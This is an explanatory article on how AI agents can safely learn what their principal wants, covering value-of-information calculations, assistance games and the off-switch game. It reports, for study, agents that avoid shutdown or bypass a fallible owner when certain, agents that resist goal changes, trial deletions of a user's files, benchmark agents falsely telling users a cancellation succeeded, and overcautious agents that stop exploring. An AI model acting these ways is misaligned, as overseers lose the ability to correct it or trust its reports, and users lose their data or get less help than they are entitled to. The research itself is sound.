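# Safe exploration by AI agents that are learning what their principal wants

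## What exploration is and why it can be dangerous

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. An agent explores when it acts in order to learn, giving up some of what it would gain by doing what currently looks best. For example, a delivery robot has to try new streets to find a shorter route, but its deliveries will be late if it keeps trying them. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards for their actions, is about when to explore and when to use what the agent already knows.

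In most work on exploration, the designer has already defined success, for example as the score in a game, and the agent only has to find out how to achieve it. An agent that acts for a principal (the person or body whose preferences it should serve) may not have such a definition. It then has to learn what the principal wants, and sometimes the quickest way is to do something and see how the principal reacts.

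Suppose an assistant program has the job of clearing 1,000 old files from its owner's drive but does not know whether the owner wants them deleted. It can ask, leave the files alone, move them to a bin from which the owner can recover them, or permanently delete one file and see what happens. The trial deletion is exploration in its simplest form. It may provide evidence about the other 999 files, but if the owner needed the deleted file, the assistant cannot recover it.

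### Learning from what people do

Researchers usually represent what the principal wants by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the candidate reward functions before seeing evidence, and uses the evidence to update these to a posterior. Almost anything can be evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated a person's behaviour around a robot as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has spelled out. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have let the robot carry on, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward.

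To use a choice as evidence, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues assume that people pick better options more often, without always picking the best:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the sum runs over all options c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The posterior is this probability multiplied by the prior, rescaled to add up to one.

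Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. It gives probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that its owner wants it to go round the rug (reward 1 for going round, 0 for crossing the rug) and 0.8 to the hypothesis that the owner prefers the short way across (with the rewards reversed). The robot shows the owner both routes, and the owner picks the way round. With β = 2, an owner who wants the robot to go round picks that route with probability 0.88, and an owner who prefers the short way picks it with probability 0.12, so the posterior for "go round" rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. With β = 0.5, which describes a rather careless chooser, it rises only to 0.29. The same choice can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the robot assumes about the owner.

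The assumption can be more complex than a single β. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot build a Tetris shape together, and the robot updates its posterior over the possible target shapes after each block the human places. How the robot should interpret a block depends on the human's whole policy, which is the rule an agent, human or machine, uses to pick its action in each situation.

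Some of the forms of evidence that Jeon and colleagues worked through require the robot to have done something first, and some do not:

| What the person does | What the person chooses among | Must the robot act first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction or answer in words | The things they could have said | No |
| Compares two behaviours | The two on offer | No, people can judge behaviour that nobody has carried out |
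| Demonstrates the task | Every way of doing it | No |
| Corrects the robot | Every other correction they could have made | Yes |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or letting it continue | Yes |
| Rewards or punishes | Approval or disapproval | Yes |

The list can be extended. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also applies the same formalism to numerical ratings and to descriptions, in which a person assigns a value to a kind of state or action.

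An agent that never does anything gets no corrections to learn from. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without showing it the house they had in mind. In one case, the assistant builds the walls too tall and the human breaks one of the surplus blocks. The assistant then works out the right height and breaks the other surplus blocks itself, without the human having to describe the wall.

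In the same work, an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to avoid risk by building almost nothing. This happened because each correct block earned a point, each wrong one lost a point, and most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training. The assistant contributed 0% of the finished structure, and the simulated human needed 203 block actions, compared with 200 when working alone. AssistanceZero, the new algorithm, predicts the human's actions and plans ahead under uncertainty about the goal. Its assistant built 27% of the structure and reduced the human's block actions to 158.

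Laidlaw and colleagues frame the task as an assistance game, a model in which a human and an agent share a reward function that only the human knows. They contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of training chat assistants. That method trains an assistant to produce single responses that raters like, which gives it little reason to ask a clarifying question.

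*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game. In each round, the human observes their own current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant learns what its response earned but not what any other response would have earned, which is the basic reason it may have to try other responses.

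An agent does not always learn much by trying things. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns on the job from how users react. A scorer labels each reaction 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting), 0 (wrong) or "unclear". Sarcasm, hedging, silence, moving on without comment and thanks for the effort rather than the result all count as unclear. The owner of the 1,000 files may well say nothing after the trial deletion, perhaps because they are content or perhaps because they haven't noticed the loss. The assistant would then have deleted a file and learned almost nothing.

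Agents can fail to follow even an explicit correction. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules. Agents complied 55.0% of the time when they were given the rules in plain language, and 70.1% when each rule came with a stated scope and a check that the agent ran as it worked.

### Regret and traps

Regret is the usual measure of how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a reference policy. If the best policy would have earned 90 over 100 steps and the agent earned 75, its regret is 15. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret after T steps is √T, the agent has lost 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

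The reference varies between papers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the human and the assistant with the best pair of policies in hindsight. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can show it what to do.

Most algorithms with guarantees of this kind essentially rely on trying every behaviour. They can do this because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. Often this assumption is made by dividing learning into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish, after which the surroundings go back to how they were. A video game can be restarted any number of times, but a surgical robot that injures a patient can't start the operation over.

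Another way to assume recovery is to assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, described this informally as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that is learning to fly cannot recover on its own from a crash.

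A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. In the Minecraft game, a misplaced block loses a point but can be removed. Files that the assistant has moved to the bin can be restored to the drive, but a permanent deletion cannot be undone.

A designer cannot always list the actions that lead into traps and forbid them, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the agent does next and how often. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small counter-example in which the same action begins both a fairly safe policy and a policy that is certain to end in a state with no exit. They therefore define safety for whole policies. An agent with no prior knowledge and no help also cannot tell which of its untried actions is the dangerous one.

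Some definitions of regret hide irreversible harm because they compare the agent with the reference policy only in the situations the agent has got itself into. After an assistant has wrongly deleted all 1,000 files, it incurs no further regret for the loss, since no policy could recover them. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path, so the loss continues to count against the agent.

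### Two meanings of safe exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is how to keep an agent's exploratory actions from having harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

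They observed that common exploration rules, such as occasionally picking an action at random, make no attempt to avoid such dangers. Rules that commit the agent to one coherent plan for a while could be worse, because following a bad plan can do more damage than acting randomly. Engineers often relied on hard-coded overrides, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Yet one can often tell in advance which way of learning is dangerous. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers can predict that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

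Amodei and colleagues classify unsafe exploration as a failure that can occur even when the designer has specified the right objective. The robot knows that it should clean, but not that outlets are dangerous. They discuss a separate case under scalable oversight, in which a robot must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper but cannot keep asking people whether they have lost something. The assistant with the old files faces both problems, because it would be exploring its owner's wishes.

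In an exchange in 2019 and 2020, AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah distinguished capability exploration, in which an agent learns how the world works and how to reach a goal it already has, from preference exploration, in which it learns what its principal wants. Hubinger called the second kind objective exploration.

Hubinger worried that an agent with a fixed goal has a motive only for capability exploration. He imagined an agent that has learned to look for the green arrow in a maze, while its designers wanted it to reach the exit. In a larger maze, it will explore to find the arrow faster. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the exit to see which people meant, so it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

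Shah answered that an agent with genuine uncertainty about its goal would have such a reason, because it would expect to choose better once it knew the goal (the value of information). Hubinger agreed, but doubted that anyone knew how to build such an agent, how to verify that they had built one, or what prior over goals to give it. The file assistant example assumes that the agent is uncertain, so the first two doubts don't apply. The third still does, because whether the assistant asks or deletes will depend heavily on how likely it initially thought it was that its principal wanted deletion.

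Shah drew the other distinction, between exploration across episodes and exploration within an episode. Across episodes, the training algorithm varies the agent's behaviour from one attempt to the next in order to collect data. It does this by following a rule that people wrote, without the agent weighing its options. Within an episode, the policy itself investigates the situation it is in. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota, would check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current match, because its training had varied such things.

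An assistant might delete a file because a training rule told it to try a random action, or because it expected to learn something from the owner's reaction. The random case is easier to reason about. Hubinger noted that if the agent's ordinary behaviour is safe and its environment is forgiving, a few random steps will be safe on average, but that a policy that has learned to explore cannot be divided into ordinary behaviour and exploratory steps. He conceded that the distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps learning after its release, without clearly separated episodes. Shah thought one could still ask whether the training process rewards the exploration.

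They also meant different things by "safe exploration". Shah said that in machine learning the phrase usually means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes, even by accident, as when a car learns to drive without a single collision. It could also mean that the agent isn't trying to deceive or hurt anyone while it explores. Shah considered these problems nearly unrelated and thought they should not share a name.

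Hubinger objected that "accident" is itself unclear, since it could mean a failure that the engineer did not intend or one that the agent did not intend. In the second sense, avoiding accidents is simply competence on the agent's part. Shah granted that the engineer's point of view would not work for very powerful systems, but said it suited systems at the time, because their engineers could use what they knew to guide training.

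*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind document by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), makes a similar division. It defines a mistake as harm that the system causes unknowingly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to handle most mistakes, and they judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment.

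Preference exploration fits this division awkwardly. If an assistant deletes a file to see how the file's owner reacts, and the owner needed it, the loss looks like a mistake because the assistant didn't know that. But it knew the owner might need the file and deliberately took the risk. If it did so because its real aim was to finish the job and asking would have caused a delay, then its aims led to the harm, and making it better at predicting which files people need would not remove the problem.

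## Deciding whether a trial action is worth its risk

An agent that can learn by acting has to compare what it might learn with what it might break. Decision theorists make this comparison with the value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after an observation minus the value of the best choice now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an agent that can question its user before acting:

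V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if the user wants θ. V(b) is the value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. To value a question q, the agent works out how likely each answer y is, what it would believe after hearing that answer (b_y) and how well it could then choose. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the highest remaining value. If no question has a positive value, it acts immediately.

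### The file example in numbers

Suppose the assistant with 1,000 old files thinks there is a 0.9 probability that its owner wants them deleted. Deleting them all is worth 10 if the owner wants that and −200 if not. Moving them to the bin is worth 8 if the owner wants them deleted and −5 if not. Leaving them alone is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the owner's time. Assume that the owner answers truthfully and would react just as clearly to a trial deletion.

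| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the files | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Move them all to the bin | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 | 6.7 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then delete or leave them | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 | 8 |
| Delete one as a test, then delete or leave the rest | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 | 8.98 |

Without further information, the assistant should use the bin, which has an expected value of 6.7. If it knew what the owner wanted, it could expect 9, so the information is worth 2.3 and a question is worth asking if the loss from asking is less than that. But a trial deletion provides the same information for an expected loss of only 0.02, because it has a 10% chance of being unwanted and would lose 0.2 if it were. An assistant that maximises expected value will therefore delete a file to find out what the owner wants.

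This depends on the owner reacting. If the owner often fails to notice, and is equally likely to stay silent whatever they want, the assistant will often have to fall back on the bin. Testing is then better than asking only if the owner gives a clear reaction more than about 57% of the time.

This calculation also depends on the assistant having thought of everything that could go wrong. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the test file is irreplaceable and that losing it would cost 5,000. This lowers the value of the test by 5, to about 3.98, well below the bin. Asking is still worth 8, provided that the owner would rescue such a file before giving permission. An assistant whose prior leaves out this possibility will still value the test at 8.98 and delete the file. Its arithmetic is correct, so more computing power would not help. Even a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that the file is irreplaceable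 is enough to make asking better than the test.

A well-known theorem states that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove a version for questions that change only what the agent knows, and not which actions are open to it or how good each one is. A trial deletion fails this condition because it also changes what is on the drive, so the action as a whole can have negative value even though the information it provides can't.

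### Asking, or acting and being corrected

Many language-model agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence is below some threshold. With a threshold of 85%, an assistant that is 90% confident would delete all 1,000 files without asking, because the rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested their calculation against such rules on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions and needed no tuning.

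Reducing uncertainty as much as possible is also the wrong aim, because an answer may tell the assistant a lot about the owner but have no bearing on the files. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method, REVOIR, with a variant that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed, and with a rule that kept asking until uncertainty had fallen far enough. With one of the models tested, these alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy.

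REVOIR also takes account of the fact that a user may correct the agent without being asked. It compares two values:

- The value of acting is the immediate reward plus what the agent expects to gain by acting again after a correction, minus the user's cost of making the correction.
- The value of asking is what the agent expects from acting after the answer, minus the costs of the question and the answer.

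In a question-answering task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose under every other method. In a simulated household, where the agent had to cook while respecting preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

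Acting first makes sense when the user can correct a wrong answer with one more message, but much less so when a file is already gone by the time the correction arrives. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can overlook a question that is useful only in combination with another. Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and real people may answer less consistently.

### Assistance games

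The calculation so far treats the owner as a source of answers. In an assistance game, the human is also a player and can choose actions partly to teach the agent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model now in use. The human and the robot share a reward function, part of which, θ, only the human knows. They start with the same prior over θ and see each other's actions.

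The robot gathers information in this game because it gets more reward once it knows θ, and the human teaches for the same reason, so designers don't have to add a separate reward for curiosity. The robot always aims to do well by the human, and only its estimate of what this requires changes. A robot that sees its owner wanting coffee every morning should learn to make coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

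In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot started with all values of θ equally likely and took this as ordinary efficient work, it would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, a robot that understands this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.04 in value from their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

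A robot can learn a lot from a human's behaviour without trying anything itself, but only if it interprets that behaviour as the human intended. If it assumes that people always act efficiently, it will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game can be reduced to a problem for a single planner who cannot see θ, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. But the number of actions the planner had to choose among still grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

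### The off-switch game

An agent that learns from its principal's corrections must leave the principal able to make them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that has three options. It can take an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know for certain. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let the action go ahead or switch the robot off.

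If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the file example without the bin, deleting at once is worth −11 and doing nothing is worth 0, while proposing the deletion and waiting is worth 9. This equals the value of asking before any deduction for asking the question, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

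The result needs the robot to be uncertain and the human to be reasonably reliable. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with the same probability whether or not they want the files deleted. The assistant should then stop waiting for approval once that error rate passes a limit, which depends on how sure it is:

| Probability that the owner wants deletion | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays | What the assistant does instead |
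|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 31% | Leaves the files alone |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 17% | Deletes without approval |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 2% | Deletes without approval |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | Deletes without approval |

An assistant that is certain what its owner wants will bypass the owner if there is any chance the owner will stop it by mistake. This may be right if its certainty is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But an assistant will behave the same way if it is wrongly certain.

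For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to that value. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If the human's decisions don't depend on U, the slope is zero, and an override leaves the robot worse off without giving it any information about U.

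A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

They also noted that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the human. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the robot know things the human does not. They found that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off when both play optimally. Adding a limited communication channel can make the robot defer less, although it never makes the two worse off overall.

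*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) re-proved the original results for a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, which a model that outputs a single best estimate does not do. The paper also showed that a person forced to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently next time, and so will look irrational to the robot. Since apparent irrationality weakens the case for deferring, a questionnaire that forces such choices could make the robot less willing to accept correction.

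### What assistants can provably learn

These models show how an ideal assistant would behave, but not whether a real one could learn to behave that way in a reasonable time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved the first guarantees on learning time for the repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward.

One obstacle is the number of policies. With 10 possible preferences, 5 human actions and 5 assistant actions, there are about 30 billion pairs of human and assistant policies. Algorithms can avoid searching through them all by using submodularity, or diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each thing the human might do. The more useful responses the list already contains, the less another one adds. This lets the algorithms find a good policy efficiently, though not always the best one.

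The pair's total reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from this 63% mark over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to factors that are constant or logarithmic in T. Ignoring those factors, the average shortfall per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

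The rate improves to √T if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The human can then spell out a new policy through a sequence of actions, and the assistant can adopt it without trial and error. Ignoring the same factors as before, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 per round takes 10,000 rounds rather than 100 million.

The assumptions leave out most of what makes the file example dangerous. The reward in each round always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that round's actions and preference. A file deleted in one round therefore cannot be missing in the next, so there are no traps. The sequence of preferences is also fixed in advance, which rules out an assistant that changes what its principal wants. The human must also follow the prescribed algorithm, changing policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The results show that learning to assist is feasible when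 mistakes do limited harm that doesn't carry over to later rounds, but they don't justify experimenting where a mistake could be permanent.

### Whether exploration needs damping

An agent that already weighs what it might learn against what it might break may not need further limits on its exploration. Shah argued in his exchange with Hubinger that such limits are needed only if the agent cannot calculate the value of information properly. In his view, an agent with the right uncertainty should act optimally given that uncertainty. He added that designers could remove exploration altogether if people supplied the same information in another way.

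Hubinger suggested that much research on safe exploration in effect limits capability exploration, and he asked whether preference exploration needs limiting too. One of his examples was Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments with goals to reach and hazards to avoid. Shah thought this work improves exploration rather than limiting it, because it helps an agent remember not to hit a wall again after seeing that doing so broke a rule.

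Shah's condition is demanding, as he partly acknowledged. He said that an agent without a well-specified distribution over objectives has no proper way to explore them. Hubinger had doubts about obtaining and verifying such a distribution, so he considered his own question still open in practice.

The file example supports Hubinger on the practical point. Suppose the designer forbids permanent deletion without permission. If the assistant's prior was right, the rule lowers the expected value by 0.98, the difference between the test and the question. If the prior left out the irreplaceable file, the rule raises it by 4.02. The designer should therefore impose the rule if they think the chance of such an omission is more than about 20%. Shah could fairly reply that this is itself a value-of-information calculation, made with the designer's better prior. But the designer has to do the calculation,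 because the assistant cannot assign a probability to something its prior leaves out.

A study by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offers some evidence on how well current agents make these judgements unaided. Reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, and very few at settings above low. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether another question would help. Mistakes did little harm in this question-answering task, so the results don't show what the same models would do with someone's files.

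Hubinger's worry about agents with a fixed goal applies even to an agent that calculates correctly, because its goal can still be wrong. Suppose training has left the file assistant with the goal of emptying the drive. Deleting everything is then its best action whatever the owner wants, so asking has zero value because no answer could change its choice. It may still experiment to find faster ways of deleting files. Hubinger expected such an agent to welcome changes that helped it pursue its goal and to resist changes to the goal itself.

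Some people dispute that the agent's willingness to be corrected should rest on uncertainty about its objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between being switched off sooner or later. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their objective.

### When the prior ends exploration too early

A bad prior can also make an agent explore too little. Suppose an assistant decides each month whether to tidy a drive. Leaving it alone is worth 0.2 a month and tidying it would actually be worth 1, but the assistant gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that any tidying will offend the owner so badly that everything afterwards is worth 0. It therefore calculates an expected value of 0.1 a month for tidying and leaves the drive alone. Doing so gives it no evidence about the hypothesis, so the probability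 is still 0.9 after a hundred months.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen even to AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, updates on everything it sees and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, but this does not guarantee that it will eventually behave well.

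"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, however poor. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the normal ones, so no observation is evidence against it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer of the prior can pick any small threshold ε. The agent's uniquely best action is then to keep following the policy for as long as it expects more than ε in reward from doing so.

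With ε = 0.05, for example, the agent gives about 95% probability to the punishing environment as long as it follows the policy. Departing from the policy can be worth at most about 0.048, so an agent that expects to earn 0.06 by following it will never try anything else. It also won't ask a question unless the policy includes asking.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the result to the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any option with a nonzero expected payout. The paper adds that the problem affects any Bayesian agent that considers environments where it cannot recover from mistakes, if the weights in its prior can be chosen freely.

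The agent with the dogmatic prior reasons the same way as the assistant that spares a file because it might be irreplaceable. Each concludes that a small gain in knowledge isn't worth the risk of a permanent loss. The assistant's caution is sensible, while the other agent's fear is baseless, but an agent can't tell which case it is in by observing the results of its usual behaviour. To find out, it has to get the missing information from someone else or take the risk.

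Designers can force an agent to keep exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, as one way to do this. But Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite an earlier result that in a fully general environment, an agent that is certain to learn an optimal policy in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those it cannot recover from. They prefer an agent that has a deliberately pessimistic prior and leaves exploration to trusted mentors.

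## Learning preferences without trying risky actions

The assistant with the 1,000 old files can learn a lot about its owner's preferences before it deletes anything. It can ask what the owner wants, show them records of earlier clean-ups and ask which they prefer, watch them tidy a folder, or describe what it might do and ask what they think. None of these methods puts a file at risk, but each takes some of the owner's time and reveals only part of what they want.

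### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Asking the person directly is often the easiest option, but the answer covers only what the agent thought to ask about and what the person remembers. An owner who agrees to let the agent delete old files may have forgotten that one of them is the only copy of a contract.

Comparing two recorded behaviours takes a person a few seconds and doesn't require them to put their wishes into words. The answer shows which behaviour they prefer, but not whether either is acceptable. Recordings also cover only situations that someone has already been in. The person also needs an accurate account of what happened. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents on jobs such as cancelling a subscription when the company obstructs them. In 184 of the 440 obstructed episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that it had cancelled, so any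 approval from the user would have been based on a false report.

The user has to do part of the work to give a demonstration, and will rarely demonstrate a disaster. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has to reach a goal on a flat map. The demonstrations led up and to the right and stopped at the goal. A reward model, a program trained to predict how the user would rate each step, inferred from them that going even further up and to the right was good. There was a trap in that direction, and no demonstration had gone near it.

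Imagined behaviour can cover situations that nobody has been in, but the person still has to judge it, and the agent has to predict what its actions would lead to. If the prediction is wrong, the person will be judging something that would not happen.

### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues called their method for learning from imagined behaviour ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has five steps:

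1. The agent records what happens in its environment, without any feedback from the user, and trains a world model on the recordings. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action.
2. The agent uses the world model to generate hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and picks the ones most worth showing.
3. The user labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
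4. The agent trains a reward model on the labels. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.
5. Only now does the agent start on the task, using both models to plan.

Ideally, the agent would show the trajectory whose labels have the highest value of information. To calculate this, it would have to consider every possible trajectory and how it would act after retraining, which is not feasible. ReQueST instead uses four simpler criteria and generates a trajectory for each:

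- **Most uncertain:** the agent trains several reward models and looks for behaviour on which they disagree.
- **Highest predicted reward:** this exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good, before the agent can act on the error.
- **Lowest predicted reward:** this checks whether the reward model has the right idea of danger and adds examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary recordings.
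- **Most novel:** the agent looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled, which helps most at the start, when its estimates of its own uncertainty are poor.

For each criterion, the agent searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here J(τ) is the trajectory's score on the criterion, p(τ) is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. With λ = 0, the agent may show the user something that could never happen. If λ is very large, the agent shows only trajectories that are likely under the world model and may miss unusual but informative cases.

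The reward model gives each step a probability of being good, neutral or unsafe. In the experiment on the flat map, these categories were worth 1, 0 and −10. A place that is good with probability 0.7 and unsafe with probability 0.1 therefore has a predicted reward of 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. The agent will avoid it unless further labels lower the estimated probability that it is unsafe.

During training, the agent on the map started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner, so it had to get round the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could ask only about places the agent had visited in training. One moved the agent towards whatever the current reward model rated highly, and the other moved it at random. A simulated user provided the labels.

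ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two methods learned to recognise none of them. Their agents got caught in the trap in 75% of tests and never completed the task.

Reddy and colleagues set up the experiment to favour ReQueST, and they describe part of it as a sanity check. They gave the agent the correct rules of movement instead of making it learn them, and they let an imagined step jump to any point on the map. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. So the 2019 result supports asking about imagined cases when the agent will face situations that its recordings don't cover.

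Collecting the initial recordings can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which could take a real robot into the states it should avoid. They responded to this concern by noting that one world model trained on such recordings can serve many later tasks, and suggested training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

### Preferences with reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues tested a related method, DROPJ, with real people. They used a car-racing game in which the car should cover as much new road as possible and stay off the grass, and a harder version with potholes and other cars.

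First, they trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes of human driving, or 800 for the version with potholes and cars. The driving was mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. A person then drove inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, going off the road on purpose in some of them. This replaced ReQueST's search for informative trajectories, which took over three minutes of computing per trajectory, so a user would have waited about four hours for 75 trajectories.

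Next, the person watched pairs of short clips from this imagined driving and said whether each clip was safe. If both were, they also said which they preferred. The answers became labels for training the reward model:

| Answer | Label for the first clip |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
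| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

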